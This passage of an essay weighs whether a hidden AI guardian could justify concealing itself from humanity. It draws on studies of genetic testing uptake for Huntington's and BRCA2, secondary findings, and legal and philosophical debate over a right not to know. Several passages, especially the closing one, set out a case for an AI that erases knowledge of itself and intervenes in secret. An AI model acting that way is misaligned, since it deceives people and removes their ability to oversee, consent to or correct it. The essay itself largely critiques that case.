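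This is more complicated in the model that includes attention, where a guardian that has never crossed someone's mind has no effect on their happiness. Within that model, a defender of secrecy could rightly say that concealment doesn't disturb such a person's peace of mind, but the model doesn't imply that the person wants to be ignorant. Once asked, they would probably be curious, because few questions matter more. In the facial-expression experiment, nearly half of the people who could only get bad news still did unpaid work to hear it, though a poor test score is much easier to bear than the loss of one's independence. The surgery patients' experience suggests that people who already suspect there is a guardian might dread the answer and still be happier in the long run for knowing it.

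Ignorance as an excuse would matter if the guardian's secrecy benefited some people and harmed others. Someone who enjoys feeling free, and who learned that the AI lets strangers die to protect that feeling, might think they ought to ask it to reveal itself. Not knowing spares them that choice, so the excuse account predicts that some people would avoid finding out. It predicts no such reluctance if the secrecy harms nobody else. But this motive can't support a claim about what an informed public would choose, because people who have heard about the victims no longer have the excuse. In the games, people who received the information chose more generously.

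The experiment on pay rates better supports the case for a hidden guardian. A medical researcher might work less hard if she knew that an AI already had the cure she was seeking, and she might prefer not to find out, as some workers in the experiment did. But if she cares more about the patients than about her sense of purpose, she might want to know, since she could then ask the AI for the cure.

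Finally, a person's ignorance of a guardian would depend on other people, since anyone who found proof could tell everyone else, much as a partner's choice could reveal a lottery result. Anna might therefore want to remain ignorant only if she expected others to do the same. Some curious people might choose not to find out for her sake, as 23 participants may have done for their partners. But when participants could decide only for themselves, 85.5% chose to learn what they had missed.

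## Genetic testing: what people say and what they do

Most of the Germans and Spaniards who said they would not want to know when they will die were answering a hypothetical question, because nobody could have told them the answer. Huntington's disease lets us compare such answers with what people do. This inherited brain disease causes uncontrolled movements, mental decline and eventually death, with symptoms usually beginning between the ages of 30 and 60. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, which a blood test can find decades before symptoms begin. *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) reported that there was still no treatment that alters the course of the disease.

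### Intentions and uptake in Huntington's disease

Before a predictive test existed, researchers began asking people at risk whether they would take one. In most of these surveys, more than half said yes. The first predictive test became available in 1986 and a more direct one in 1993, but far fewer people came forward for testing than the surveys had suggested.

The best national figure comes from the United Kingdom, where all 23 centres that offer the test pooled their records. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted 9,407 tests between 1993 and 2014. To turn this into a rate of uptake, they needed to know how many people could have taken the test, and no register lists them. They estimated the number in three steps:

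1. Take the share of adults who have the disease, about 12.3 in every 100,000, and work out how many people that makes.
2. Multiply by 4.2, because studies of families find about 4.2 people at 50% risk for each person with symptoms.
3. Add the people who joined the at-risk group during the period, as doctors diagnosed new cases in other families.

Adults at 50% risk took about 8,400 tests between 1994 and 2014, and by this method roughly 48,000 people could have taken one. Uptake was 17.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 18.0%. That interval does not account for uncertainty about how common the disease is. When Baig and colleagues tried other plausible values for the first two steps, uptake ranged from 13.7% to 26.8%. Even at the highest estimate, about three-quarters of people at risk had not taken the test.

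They also collected figures from elsewhere.

| Place | Period | Reported uptake | Same method as the UK study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1994–2014 | 17.4% | Yes |
| Victoria, Australia | 1996–2003 | 15.4% | Yes |
| Northern Ireland | 1990–2009 | 12.3% to 14.6% | Yes |
| Netherlands | 1987–1997 | 24% | No |
| Canada | 1987–2000 | 18% | No |
| Greece | 1995–2008 | 8.6% | No |
| France | 1993–1999 | 5% | No |
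| Slovenia | 1997–2007 | 44.7% | No |

The figures from the three places that used the same method are close. Slovenia's figure is high largely because the researchers there divided the number of tests by the number of at-risk people they had identified, which leaves out every family they missed.

Demand for the test fell after the first five years, probably because some of the early participants had been waiting for it. British centres carried out an average of 535 tests a year on adults at 50% risk in those five years and 362 a year after that. Among those who took the test and gave a reason, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7% wanted to plan their future. Only 9.6% mentioned hope of future treatments. The minority who took the test valued knowing their result even though it could not improve their health.

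### Why 83% untested is not 83% avoiding

If 17.4% of people at risk have taken the test, more than 80% have not. Yet Offer and colleagues' meta-analysis found an avoidance rate of only 40% for information about Huntington's disease. The figures differ mainly because they are percentages of different groups.

The 40% comes from six studies with 1,082 participants in all. The largest, by Bernhardt and colleagues, covered 478 people at a German centre. Baig and colleagues point out that it measured uptake among people who had already come for counselling. About half of them (248) completed the test. A study of this kind leaves out anyone who never contacts a clinic. Another of the six, by Meissen and Berchek, asked 56 at-risk Americans what they intended to do, and intentions had proved unreliable.

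Some invented numbers show how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose that 100 people are at risk, 30 of them go to a clinic, and 17 of those take the test. A researcher at the clinic would correctly report that 13 of the 30 people seen there, or 43%, turned the test down. A researcher with national records would correctly report that 83% of everyone at risk is untested.

The clinic's figure underestimates the proportion of at-risk people who choose not to know if such people tend to stay away from clinics. The national figure overestimates it because it includes people who never made a choice. Baig and colleagues note that many people at risk may not know that a relative has the disease. Others can't easily travel to a centre, take time off work or find support, although distance probably matters less in Britain than in larger countries. Money can also deter people who would like to know.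 According to *Huntington's disease*, a guide for hospital doctors, British insurers may ask for the result of a predictive test when someone applies for more than £500,000 of cover.

Some untested people have only put the decision off. Hensman Moss and colleagues include an account by a man who learned in his mid-thirties that his grandmother had had the disease. He waited until he and his partner wanted children, then took the test and found that he carried the mutation. For about two years he would have counted as untested. The median age at testing in Britain was 37, so many younger untested people may still take the test.

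Even so, many people at risk clearly know about the test and don't want it. Hensman Moss and colleagues describe more than three-quarters as choosing not to have it, and Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) puts the figure as high as 90%. Both treat being untested as a choice, which overstates how many people have decided against the test, but no plausible correction would bring uptake near the majority that early surveys led researchers to expect.

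### Predicting one's own wishes

The early surveys consistently overestimated how many people would get tested. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, a plan for research on testing for Paget's disease of bone, reviews this history and reports that some people who had said they would take a Huntington's test did not, but nobody who had said they would refuse it went on to take it. An intention to refuse therefore predicted what people did much better than an intention to accept.

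A survey about a distant and frightening test can exaggerate how many people want to know. People who say yes may be imagining the relief of good news, or the kind of person they would like to be, while the appointment and the weeks of waiting are still far away. Those who say no may already have thought about the bad result.

This helps the argument for a hidden guardian more than it hurts it. If Huntington's disease is typical, people who tell an interviewer they would rather not know about a guardian probably mean it, and some who say they would want to know would change their minds once they could find out. The experiments by Ho and colleagues also support this, since people turned down real websites more often than imaginary offers.

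But many people at risk of Huntington's disease have watched a parent become ill, and have had years to think about whether they want to know. Most people asked about a guardian in an interview would have to form a preference on the spot, so their refusals could be much less settled.

People who find out can also be glad they did, even when the news is bad. Another contributor to the paper by Hensman Moss and colleagues was born on the day doctors diagnosed their mother. Not knowing had felt like "a dark rain cloud". The test showed the mutation, and the clinic gave poor support and outdated information, but the contributor was pleased to have taken the test and used the result to move ahead faster with travel and other plans. They thought testing would not be the right choice for everyone. One story proves little about how most people would react, and people who regret a test may be less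 inclined to write about it.

A person can also want only part of the answer. The Huntington's mutation is a stretch of DNA that repeats too many times, and longer stretches tend to bring earlier symptoms. Hensman Moss and colleagues report that some carriers do not want to know how long theirs is. They have accepted that they will get the disease but would rather not have even a rough idea of when. This fits the surveys in which the exact date of death was the answer people refused most often.

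### Secondary findings, which most people accept

Huntington's disease is an extreme case because the news is grave and nothing can be done. Modern sequencing raises a milder version of the question of whether to know. A laboratory that reads a large part of someone's DNA to explain a kidney disease, for example, may also find a raised risk of cancer. Genetic results like this, unrelated to the reason for the test, are called secondary findings. When researchers ask people in advance whether they want such results, nearly all say yes.

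*Participant Choice towards Receiving Potential Additional Findings* (O'Shea, Wood and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the consent forms of 210 people in an Australian study of inherited kidney disease. Fifteen, or 7%, declined any secondary findings. The researchers would have had to follow these choices, but they did not search for secondary findings and returned none.

*Return of individual research results* (Sayeed, Califf and colleagues, 2021) reported on 1,890 volunteers in the Project Baseline Health Study, an American study that follows people's health over several years. The study offered participants their genetic results, though most had no particular disease to explain. At enrolment, 104 of them (5.5%) opted out of receiving these results. In a later survey of 1,059 participants, only 7.4% said they were nervous about their results in general, while 54.9% said they were excited to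 learn more about their health.

People who volunteer for a study that promises to return their data probably want information more than the general public does. The opt-out rate may also depend on how the choice is presented. At Stanford, 1.9% of participants opted out, compared with 16.1% at Duke University's site in Durham, North Carolina. The difference remained after Sayeed and colleagues adjusted for age, race, education and income, and they offer no explanation. Staff at the two sites may have described the option differently.

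The Australian figures raise the same suspicion. Adult kidney specialists had obtained consent from 13 of the 15 people who declined, and none of the 58 people who spoke to a children's kidney specialist declined. The patients' ages could explain this, since families with a sick child may want as much information as possible. O'Shea and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They also found that people with another genetic disorder in the family declined more often (19% compared with 5%), although the 19% represents only five people. Perhaps these people, like those at risk of Huntington's disease, had a clearer idea of what such news is like.

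The effect is larger still when people have to ask for the results themselves. *Incidental Findings with Genomic Testing* (Roche and Berg, 2015) compares two ways of offering them. In a group of 200 patients who decided when they consented to sequencing, 93.5% wanted secondary findings. Most of the patients were children whose parents decided for them, and 15% of those who signed for a child requested categories of result that the laboratory did not offer for children, despite counselling beforehand. Some may have asked for everything without taking in the choices.

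The second approach comes from a research project in North Carolina in which Roche and Berg took part. Adults automatically received any result that doctors could act on. Some could also choose among six further categories, including the gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease that James Watson did not want to hear about. Staff explained the categories, told people not to decide during the visit, and left it to them to get in touch if they wanted any of the results. In the early data, only a minority had got in touch.

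The two groups were offered different things, because the North Carolina choices covered only results with little medical use. But Roche and Berg give good reasons to think the procedure mattered too. People who must decide on the spot may say yes just in case, or because refusing a doctor's offer feels odd. They may also assume the researchers already have the results, or that saying no would delay the research. People who can decide later have time to think and talk to their families, and they can put off the decision indefinitely without refusing anything.

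So the same public can look eager for information or indifferent to it, depending on what happens to people who do nothing. Someone who never calls the study may not want the result, may plan to call next month, or may have forgotten. This complicates the suggestion that a guardian could stay quiet unless asked, and then answer truthfully. Few people might ask, but the silence of the rest would not show that they preferred not to know.

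### Control over the disease

People are also more likely to want results they can use. Flatau, Reitt and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic information and a person's right not to know*, surveyed 518 people in Germany, including patients, health workers and members of the public. Of these, 88% said they would want to know if a genetic test revealed a risk of breast cancer that doctors could help to prevent or treat, compared with 69% if it revealed a risk of various cancers that nobody could prevent.

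The 19-point drop is substantial, but more than two-thirds of the respondents still wanted news they could do nothing about. Control over the disease also does not explain the whole pattern, because 17% would refuse to hear about a risk of heart attack but only 10% about a risk of dementia. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the cases differed in other ways, such as how much detail the questionnaire gave about the symptoms.

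Between 3% and 4% of respondents rejected disclosure when the questionnaire mentioned unspecified diseases or disorders, but between 5% and 25% did when it named a disease and described its consequences. Flatau and colleagues suggest that people who think about a test in the abstract focus on its main purpose, helping them, and notice the possible distress only when the case becomes concrete. This could partly explain why so many people said they would take a Huntington's test and then did not.

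A defender of the hidden guardian could also use the survey's finding that the best-informed respondents were the least eager to know, since the argument concerns what an informed public would choose. When asked whether they wanted to hear about any genetic risk that a test happened to reveal, 37% of the 47 doctors and medical students said yes, compared with 70% of people who did not work in health care. Among people with more schooling, 57% said yes, compared with 77% of those with less.

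But knowledge also seems to have made people more selective about when they wanted to know. Of the doctors and students, 24% wanted to know only if they could do something to prevent the disease, compared with 14% of people outside health care. If an informed public reasoned about a guardian in the same way, it would want to know about one that responded to people, as Ben does in the regret model.

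### Wanting the result and wanting to be asked

A person who turns down a result may still care very much that somebody offered it. The rates so far concern the result and don't directly measure how people feel about the offer. Cléophat, Dorval and colleagues (2021), in *Whether, when, how, and how much?*, looked at both. They held eight discussion groups in Montreal and Quebec City with 61 people, 29 of whom had had cancer. Everyone imagined being a cancer patient whose sequencing had turned up something else. The five examples were a tendency to high cholesterol, a predisposition to Alzheimer's disease, variants linked to two inherited disorders (Wilson's disease and cystic fibrosis), and a variant of unknown meaning.

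People disagreed about which of these they would want to hear. Most would want to know about Alzheimer's disease so they could warn their families and plan, but one woman feared that knowing would "poison my life for nothing". Some thought the variant of unknown meaning might one day matter, and others saw no point in worrying about something scientists could not interpret.

Participants agreed much more about who should decide. They generally thought that patients should have the choice, and that having it mattered most when the disease was serious. They wanted doctors to discuss this choice before the test, and to ask separately about findings that doctors can act on, findings that they can't, and findings that nobody understands. One cancer survivor saw no reason to impose news on a patient who couldn't use it, but wanted the patient to decide in advance. Some participants, however, thought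 that doctors should reveal a finding regardless, particularly if it had implications for the patient's children.

A sample of 61 people in one Canadian province is too small and local to show how common these views are, and discussion groups tend to bring out agreement. In the German survey, 66% of respondents opposed letting a doctor override a patient's decision not to know, and another 21% would accept it only in exceptional cases, such as matters of life and death. When respondents had to rank the patient's autonomy against the doctor's duty of care, 68% put autonomy first.

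However, 35% agreed that their doctor should know all their genetic findings and decide which to pass on, as did 46% of people with ten years of schooling or less. A sizeable minority would apparently let somebody they trust choose for them, which comes closer to supporting a hidden guardian than any refusal of a test result does. But these people would know that the doctor existed, held the results and was leaving some out. They could also change their minds, or change doctors. Delegating a decision is itself a choice, and people can make it only if they know there is a decision to delegate.

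Professional rules moved in the same direction. Roche and Berg recount that in 2013 a working group of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that, whenever a doctor ordered sequencing, the laboratory should also check a short list of genes linked to preventable or treatable conditions and report what it found. The recommendation gave patients no chance to decline. After critics objected, the College accepted that patients could opt out. The dispute was about whether patients needed to be asked, given that nearly everyone says yes to such findings.

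The same distinction applies to a hidden guardian. Suppose a survey showed that 90% of people would rather not know about one. Nearly all of them might still want to make that decision themselves. A guardian that concealed itself because of this result would follow their preference not to know but disregard any wish to decide for themselves.

### Iceland's BRCA2 carriers

Doctors can ask patients whether they want to know a genetic result before the test is done, but in Iceland researchers already had results for people they had not yet asked. The Reykjavik company deCODE genetics has collected DNA from a large part of the population to study the causes of disease. In 2015 it reported that it had sequenced the genomes of 2,636 Icelanders and used them to fill gaps in simpler genetic data from about 104,000 others. It could also use the country's detailed family trees and the genes of relatives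 to estimate the genes of people who had never given a sample.

This data showed who carried a harmful mutation in BRCA2, a gene that normally helps to repair DNA. One mutation accounts for most of the Icelandic cases. It greatly raises a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and also raises a man's risk of prostate cancer. Kári Stefánsson, the company's founder, said the company could identify about 2,000 carriers at the push of a button. Most did not know they were carriers and had never asked.

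Stefánsson wanted to warn them. Carriers can have frequent scans or preventive surgery, so some would die if they weren't told, and he thought it absurd to let people die of a danger that others could see. But people had given their DNA for research without agreeing to hear about their own risks, and some carriers had given no DNA at all. Telling them would take away any chance to exercise a right not to know. The company did not get permission to approach them.

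Asking only the carriers whether they wished to know their BRCA2 status would have revealed it to them, so the company had to make the same offer to everyone. In 2018 it opened a website where any adult in Iceland could request their result. Tens of thousands of people used it, more than a tenth of the population.

Icelanders who heard about the offer and decided against it were deliberately ignorant of their BRCA2 status. But most of the population did not ask, and as in North Carolina, they cannot all be counted as having refused. Some had no family history of cancer and saw no reason to ask, some had taken a test elsewhere, and some presumably never heard of the website or kept meaning to visit it.

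Under this arrangement, a carrier who never asks may develop a cancer that a warning could have prevented. For that patient, an AI acting as a hidden guardian and quietly preventing the cancer would do better than a company that knows about the risk and waits. Icelanders, however, could argue openly about a database they knew existed, with a company they could criticise and authorities they could vote out. They could have that argument only because deCODE had said publicly what it could find.

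## What the right not to know protects, and whether it exists

Part of the Icelandic dispute was whether people can have a right not to be told about a genetic risk they have never thought about. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about this, and some deny that anyone has a right not to know. The question matters for a hidden guardian, which also withholds a fact people haven't asked about. If a right already protects people from being told such facts, the guardian's silence might respect it.

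### What the law provides

Discussions of the right not to know usually start from two international texts from 1997. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights, entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed" (Article 10(2), quoted in *The best interests of the child and the return of results*). UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which deals with genetic results in particular, calls for respect for the "right of every individual to decide whether or not to be informed" (Article 5(c), quoted by the legal scholar Graeme Laurie in *Recognizing the Right Not to Know*, 2014).

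The Convention allows national law to restrict the patient's wish not to know, in the patient's own interest or to protect other people. The official commentary gives the example of a patient who has a predisposition to a disease and could take steps to prevent it. A doctor might tell such a patient despite that wish.

Mirshekari and Zargari (2025), in *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know*, doubt that the Convention or the declaration creates a right. The Convention refers only to wishes and binds only the countries that have ratified it, while the declaration binds nobody. The declaration's official wording does call this a right, although they think it doesn't. The right not to know protects a decision, so someone who never hears that there is anything to decide gets no benefit from it, even if they are comfortable not knowing.

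Belgian and French laws of 2002 require doctors to respect a patient's wish not to be informed, unless silence would endanger others. An Italian law of 2017, according to *Medicolegal and ethical concerns in genetic tests communication*, also lets patients name a relative or another person they trust to receive the information and consent on their behalf. This might suit the one-third of German respondents who wanted their doctor to know everything and decide what to pass on, though the Italian law leaves the choice of person to the patient.

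In the United States, the main dispute was over the 2013 policy of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, which at first gave patients no way to decline certain secondary findings. According to *Requiring genetic knowledge* (Chico, 2015), the policy covered 24 conditions. One is a susceptibility to malignant hyperthermia, a potentially fatal reaction to certain anaesthetics. People who know they are susceptible can eliminate the risk by avoiding those anaesthetics. The College thought its policy interfered with patients' autonomy but put preventing harm first, until it accepted an opt-out in April 2014. Chico also describes a Dutch hospital that went on refusing the test to patients who did not want to hear about relevant unexpected findings.

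Even where the law recognises the right, it is narrow. Davies and Savulescu (2021) describe it in *The right not to know* as a patient's right not to be told certain things by certain professionals, such as their doctor. Suppose John learns that he has Huntington's disease and tells his daughter Jane, who would rather not have known that she was at risk. He has not violated her right, because it applies only to those professionals and not to her father. The right usually covers information about the person's own health, although *Integrating Genetic Information into the Electronic Health Record* considers extending it to adolescents whose genetic results show that a parent is not their biological parent.

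### Autonomy and privacy

The bioethicist Roberto Andorno bases the right not to know on autonomy, because deciding what to hear about oneself is part of directing one's own life. Davies and Savulescu retell his example of Peter, who takes part in a study and chooses not to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. Dive (2021) explains in *From a Right to a Preference* that a person who wants this protection must therefore explicitly "activate" it. Nobody else can do so by guessing what the person would want.

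This leaves out people who have had no chance to choose. If Peter has a sister, she may share his mutations, but she is not in the study and hasn't said whether she wants to know. Andorno's account doesn't explain why anyone should hesitate before telling her.

In a reply to Andorno, Laurie agrees with much of what he says but starts from privacy, partly because it covers harder cases that autonomy cannot resolve. On Laurie's account, people are entitled to a measure of "psychological privacy", which unwarranted disclosures can invade. The bioethicist Benjamin Berkman describes the idea more fully in *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*. Privacy in this sense means that others leave a person alone, physically and mentally, and it protects the person's sense of self. Unexpected news about a person can breach their privacy even if they never said they didn't want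 to hear it.

Peter's sister therefore has some protection before anyone has spoken to her, but other considerations can outweigh it. Laurie asks whether there is a treatment, how severe the condition is and how likely it is to develop. Her doctor has a reason to keep quiet if she might have a gene for an untreatable dementia, but a reason to speak if she might have one for a preventable cancer. Laurie doesn't want courts to turn this into a strict rule. "Discretion and not duty should be the watchword", he writes in *Privacy and the right not to know* (2014). He predicts that people who receive unwanted news about themselves will seldom win a legal remedy, and he does not regret this, because the judgments involved are subtle.

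Discretion requires a professional to guess what someone would want, and the guess can be badly wrong. Husted, in *Autonomy and a right not to know* (2014), repeats a case from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. A man with a mild form of adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that healthy women can carry, did not want his diagnosis discussed with his family. Years later, one of his nieces had two sons with a more severe form, and her sister had a son with the disease. Both families bitterly resented that nobody had warned them. The reason for the silence was the uncle's confidentiality, but a doctor who had kept quiet to protect the nieces' peace of mind would have served them no better.

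### When a question gives the answer away

Asking the relative seems better than guessing, but the question itself can reveal what she might not want to know. Tiller and Otlowski (2025) give an invented example in *Clinicians' discretion to contact patients' at-risk relatives about their genetic risk*. Cassie has a variant of the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Each of her parents, siblings and children has a 50% chance of having it too. She is on bad terms with her sister Molly, who knows nothing about the variant, so she asks her doctor to write to Molly.

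If the doctor writes to ask whether Molly would like to hear about a genetic risk in her family, Molly learns that there is one. She can still refuse a test and never find out whether she has the variant, but it is too late to refuse to hear about the risk.

Davies and Savulescu sum up the problem as "the asking does the telling". They adapt John Stuart Mill's example of a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge. If a bystander asks, "Do you want to know whether that bridge is safe?", the traveller will guess that it isn't, because people don't ask this about safe bridges.

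How much a question reveals depends on who else the doctor would have asked. Suppose that 1 in 100 people has a certain mutation, and that a doctor who knows everyone's results asks everyone who has it and 1 in 100 of those who don't. Among 10,000 patients, the doctor will ask 100 with the mutation and 99 without. A patient who is asked, and who knows how the doctor chooses whom to ask, should raise their estimate of their chance of having the mutation from 1% to about 50%. If the doctor asks all 10,000, the estimate should stay at 1%.

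This explains why routine offers avoid the problem. When doctors offer every pregnant woman screening for Down's syndrome, she learns nothing about her own pregnancy from the offer. Iceland's website worked the same way. Patients can also state their wishes before a test, when nobody knows the result, and Laurie suggests a register where people could record refusals in advance. Even then, a refusal can reveal what the patient didn't want to know. Davies and Savulescu imagine a patient who is willing to hear every possible diagnosis but one. If her doctor then has no diagnosis to give her, she will know it is the one she refused to hear.

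Molly has recorded no wishes in advance, and scholars disagree about whether a letter would violate her right not to know. *Genomic findings with familial implications* reports both positions. Some say the letter leaves the right intact because she can still decide whether to take a test. Others say a person may also prefer not to know about a raised risk. The two sides are describing different information. The letter would tell Molly about her raised risk without giving her a choice, but she could still choose whether to learn what a test would show.

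In practice, regulators and professional bodies look mainly at how much the news could help. In May 2025 Australia's privacy regulator confirmed that, with a patient's consent, clinicians may use contact details the patient gives them to warn a relative of a serious risk that the warning could reduce. They do not need the relative's consent to use the details, because they have no practical way to ask for it first. *Cascade counselling and testing* (de Wert, van El and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Society of Human Genetics, also favours contacting relatives directly when they face a high risk of serious harm that they could avoid. It advises more caution when the gene seldom causes disease or doctors can do little about it.

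Tiller and Otlowski quote a 2003 Australian inquiry that considered it "reasonable to assume" that people would only rarely not want to know about a serious and reducible risk. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, and some evidence supports it. In a survey, 1,030 Australians overwhelmingly wanted to hear about genetic risks that doctors could act on. When a South Australian genetics service contacted relatives directly, the share who took a test almost doubled.

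The assumption may not hold for every kind of news. People seem more willing to tell relatives about a result that could affect them than to hear such news themselves. In the German survey by Flatau and colleagues, 85% of respondents would consider telling their relatives about such a result, but only 58% would always want to be told when a relative was affected.

But if a doctor wrongly assumes that Molly would want to know, she finds out at once and can complain. If the doctor wrongly assumes that she would not, she may never discover that anyone made the assumption. Hypothetical consent is therefore a riskier reason for silence than for disclosure.

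### Whether choosing ignorance defeats autonomy

Some philosophers think autonomy cannot support a right to ignorance, because people need information to direct their lives. Harris and Keywood (2001), in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy*, accept that a person can freely give up some future freedom, as people do when they join an army or a religious order. They think ignorance of crucial facts is different, because someone who lacks them is "not in a position to be self-governing". In one of their cases, summarised by Dive, a laboratory tests a patient's blood for HIV by mistake and the result is positive. The patient does not want to know their HIV status and intends to go on having unprotected sex with several partners, but does not want to harm them. The patient's ignorance frustrates their own wish to avoid harming their partners.

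Refusing a genetic result can also affect decisions that the patient does not connect with it. People with long QT syndrome, a heart-rhythm disorder, should avoid certain drugs because they raise the risk of sudden death. Chico cites a list of 166 such drugs, including some antibiotics and antidepressants. Someone who declines to hear that they have the mutation may later take one of them without knowing the risk.

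The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes compares people who refuse relevant genetic information to a driver who chooses to wear a blindfold. David Ost argued in 1984 that the very idea of a right not to know is incoherent. As Dive reconstructs it, his argument runs:

1. People have rights because they are autonomous.
2. To be autonomous, a person must be rational.
3. Refusing relevant information is irrational.
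4. So a person who refuses it is not autonomous, and has no right to refuse.

If this argument worked, a patient who declined one test result would lose every other right too, including the right to refuse surgery. The third step is also doubtful, because in the regret and belief models a person can have consistent reasons for preferring not to know.

Harris and Keywood's argument is harder to answer. Davies and Savulescu distinguish "informational" decisions about whether to receive some information from "practical" decisions that the information would affect, such as whether to have children. Someone whose parent had Huntington's disease can learn a great deal about the disease, know that their own risk is 50%, and decide on that basis not to take the test. Their later practical decisions will be less informed, but they made an informed decision to accept that. Andorno and the lawyers Jonathan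 Herring and Charles Foster defend the right in a similar way.

Davies and Savulescu also reject the idea that people are either autonomous or not. They compare two people who do not know whether they have the Huntington's mutation. Elizabeth lived in the nineteenth century, before there was a test, and Joe lives today and has refused one. If lacking this fact means that Joe isn't autonomous, then Elizabeth wasn't either, and neither was almost anyone else in history. If only facts a person could obtain count, then Elizabeth was autonomous and Joe isn't, although he may know everything she did and more. Every new genetic test would also leave more people without autonomy. It makes more sense to say that autonomy comes in degrees, and that Joe can give up some of it and still have enough.

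The reply works for Joe because he knows what he is refusing. Davies and Savulescu contrast him with a patient who hears only that something has come up in their test results and refuses to hear more. They do not think this patient's decision is even minimally informed. They argue that both defenders and critics of the right should accept that patients must at least know there is a choice to make and roughly what it is about.

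### Relatives and the benefits of knowing

Even an informed refusal can affect other people. Rhodes argues that people have a duty to learn genetic facts that matter to their close relatives. Tuija Takala, a philosopher who defends the right, replies that doctors can often give relatives the information they need without telling the person who doesn't want it.

This will not work in every family. Bortolotti's *The relative importance of undesirable truths* discusses a case in which Francis and his son George may both have the gene for Huntington's disease. George wants to know and Francis does not. If George takes the test and it is positive, Francis must have the gene too, and George would find it hard to hide this from him. We could guarantee Francis's ignorance only by stopping George from taking the test or from talking freely to his father. The right that Davies and Savulescu describe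 would not stop George from doing either, because it binds only professionals.

Under English law, doctors must weigh such interests case by case. In *ABC v St George's*, a man with Huntington's disease had refused to let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter about it. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a genetics and fertility charity, the judge recognised a new duty to weigh a third party's interest in knowing about a serious risk. The ruling doesn't require doctors to disclose the risk in every case.

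Berkman's objection concerns the patient's own good. He imagines doctors sequencing a patient's genome to look for a rare disorder. The patient has ticked a box declining secondary findings, but the doctors discover a high risk of an inherited colon cancer that is treatable if caught early and nearly always fatal otherwise. Berkman thinks doctors should report findings like this without asking patients whether they want them. He limits the proposal to serious conditions for which the evidence is strong and medicine can help, so it does not cover Huntington's disease.

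Berkman compares two mistakes doctors can make, telling someone who did not want to know and not telling someone who did. He expects the first to be rare, citing a survey of nearly 5,000 people in which 98% wanted to hear about preventable threats to their lives. He also thinks it does less harm than people fear, because they tend to overestimate how long bad news will upset them. The second mistake can be fatal. Chico cites an observational study of Li-Fraumeni syndrome, which causes many kinds of cancer. Everyone in the group that had regular scans and tests survived, compared with 21% of those who went without them. Berkman also doubts that a ticked box on a consent form is good evidence of what patients want, since many do not read the forms carefully and people change their minds.

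This is a good case for telling people by default, but a less convincing one against the right, which exists partly to protect the few people who do not want what nearly everyone else wants. A patient who has thought about it and still refuses is not refusing by accident. Berkman expects patients with strong reasons to speak up, and there would be little point in that if doctors ignored them. He also notes the irony that the American policy of 2013 required doctors to remain deliberately ignorant of what their patients wanted.

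### A right or a preference

Dive thinks that much of this debate is confused because people mean different things by a right. She uses a distinction drawn by the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld:

- A person has a *liberty* to do something if and only if they have no duty not to do it.
- A person has a *claim* that someone else do something if and only if that other person owes them a duty to do it.

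Dive regards the right to know as a liberty. People may look for information about their own health, but no particular doctor has to supply it. A right not to know would be of little use unless it were a claim that obliged the doctor to keep quiet. The right not to know therefore doesn't follow from the right to know.

She also accuses Takala of a logical mistake. Takala argues that if people had a duty to know their genetic information, they would have no right to remain ignorant of it. Takala then argues that they have no such duty, and concludes that they have the right. This argument has the same form as "if it is snowing, it is cold; it is not snowing; so it is not cold".

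The criticism is only half right. By Hohfeld's definition, having no duty to know something is the same as having a liberty to remain ignorant of it. If Takala is right that there is no duty, Molly does nothing wrong by throwing the doctor's letter away unread. But Takala has not shown that the doctor had a duty not to send it.

Dive concludes that not wanting to know is better understood as a preference than as a right, and that doctors should take it seriously but weigh it against other things, such as whether the information would help patients lead the lives they want. Mirshekari and Zargari are more critical. They point out that a right to something often does not imply a right to its opposite. A right to basic education does not imply an equally important right to refuse it, and a right not to be tortured does not imply a right to be tortured. They also consider a separate right not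 to know unnecessary, because human rights law already protects people's privacy and autonomy. But if existing law already protects people from unwanted information, this objection is only to giving that protection a separate name.

Critics of the right also object that people who don't know their risks fail to seek treatment early, which harms them and burdens the health service. This objection is strong for an infectious disease such as HIV, because ignorance can endanger others directly. For most genetic diseases, however, the objection would apply equally to patients who refuse treatment, which the law generally allows.

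These writers disagree less in practice than in theory. Harris and Keywood deny that a wish for ignorance overrides competing claims, but accept that doctors need not always force information on people. Dive thinks doctors should weigh the wish, and Berkman's proposal does not apply to incurable diseases. So under almost any of these views, someone who understands Huntington's disease and declines the test, as Joe does, could remain ignorant.

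### What each justification implies for a guardian

A right not to know can justify withholding information from someone, but not acting on it in secret. If Berkman's patient declines to hear about colon cancer, that doesn't permit the doctor to slip a preventive drug into the patient's food, because that would be treatment without consent, however much good it did. Tegmark's protector god keeps silent but also intervenes. Even if its silence respected people's right not to know, its interventions would need a separate justification.

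Andorno's account doesn't support the silence either, since nobody has activated a right not to know about a guardian. An AI that had erased all knowledge of itself would have made that impossible. But people could choose in advance, using something like Laurie's register to record that they would rather not hear about a guardian if anyone ever discovered one. As long as the organisers put the question to everyone, regardless of whether a guardian existed, it would raise the possibility without revealing the answer. The register would be a reason to keep the guardian secret from the people who had signed it, but not from anyone else.

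Laurie's account is more promising for a defender of secrecy because it covers people who have not been able to choose. The defender could say that news of a guardian would badly damage many people's sense of who they are, that only tampering with their memories could make them forget it, and that they could do nothing about it. Asking them first would give the secret away. A doctor can have the same reasons for not telling Peter's sister about a gene for an untreatable dementia. If the doctor respects her privacy by staying silent, perhaps a guardian who stays hidden respects everyone's privacy too.

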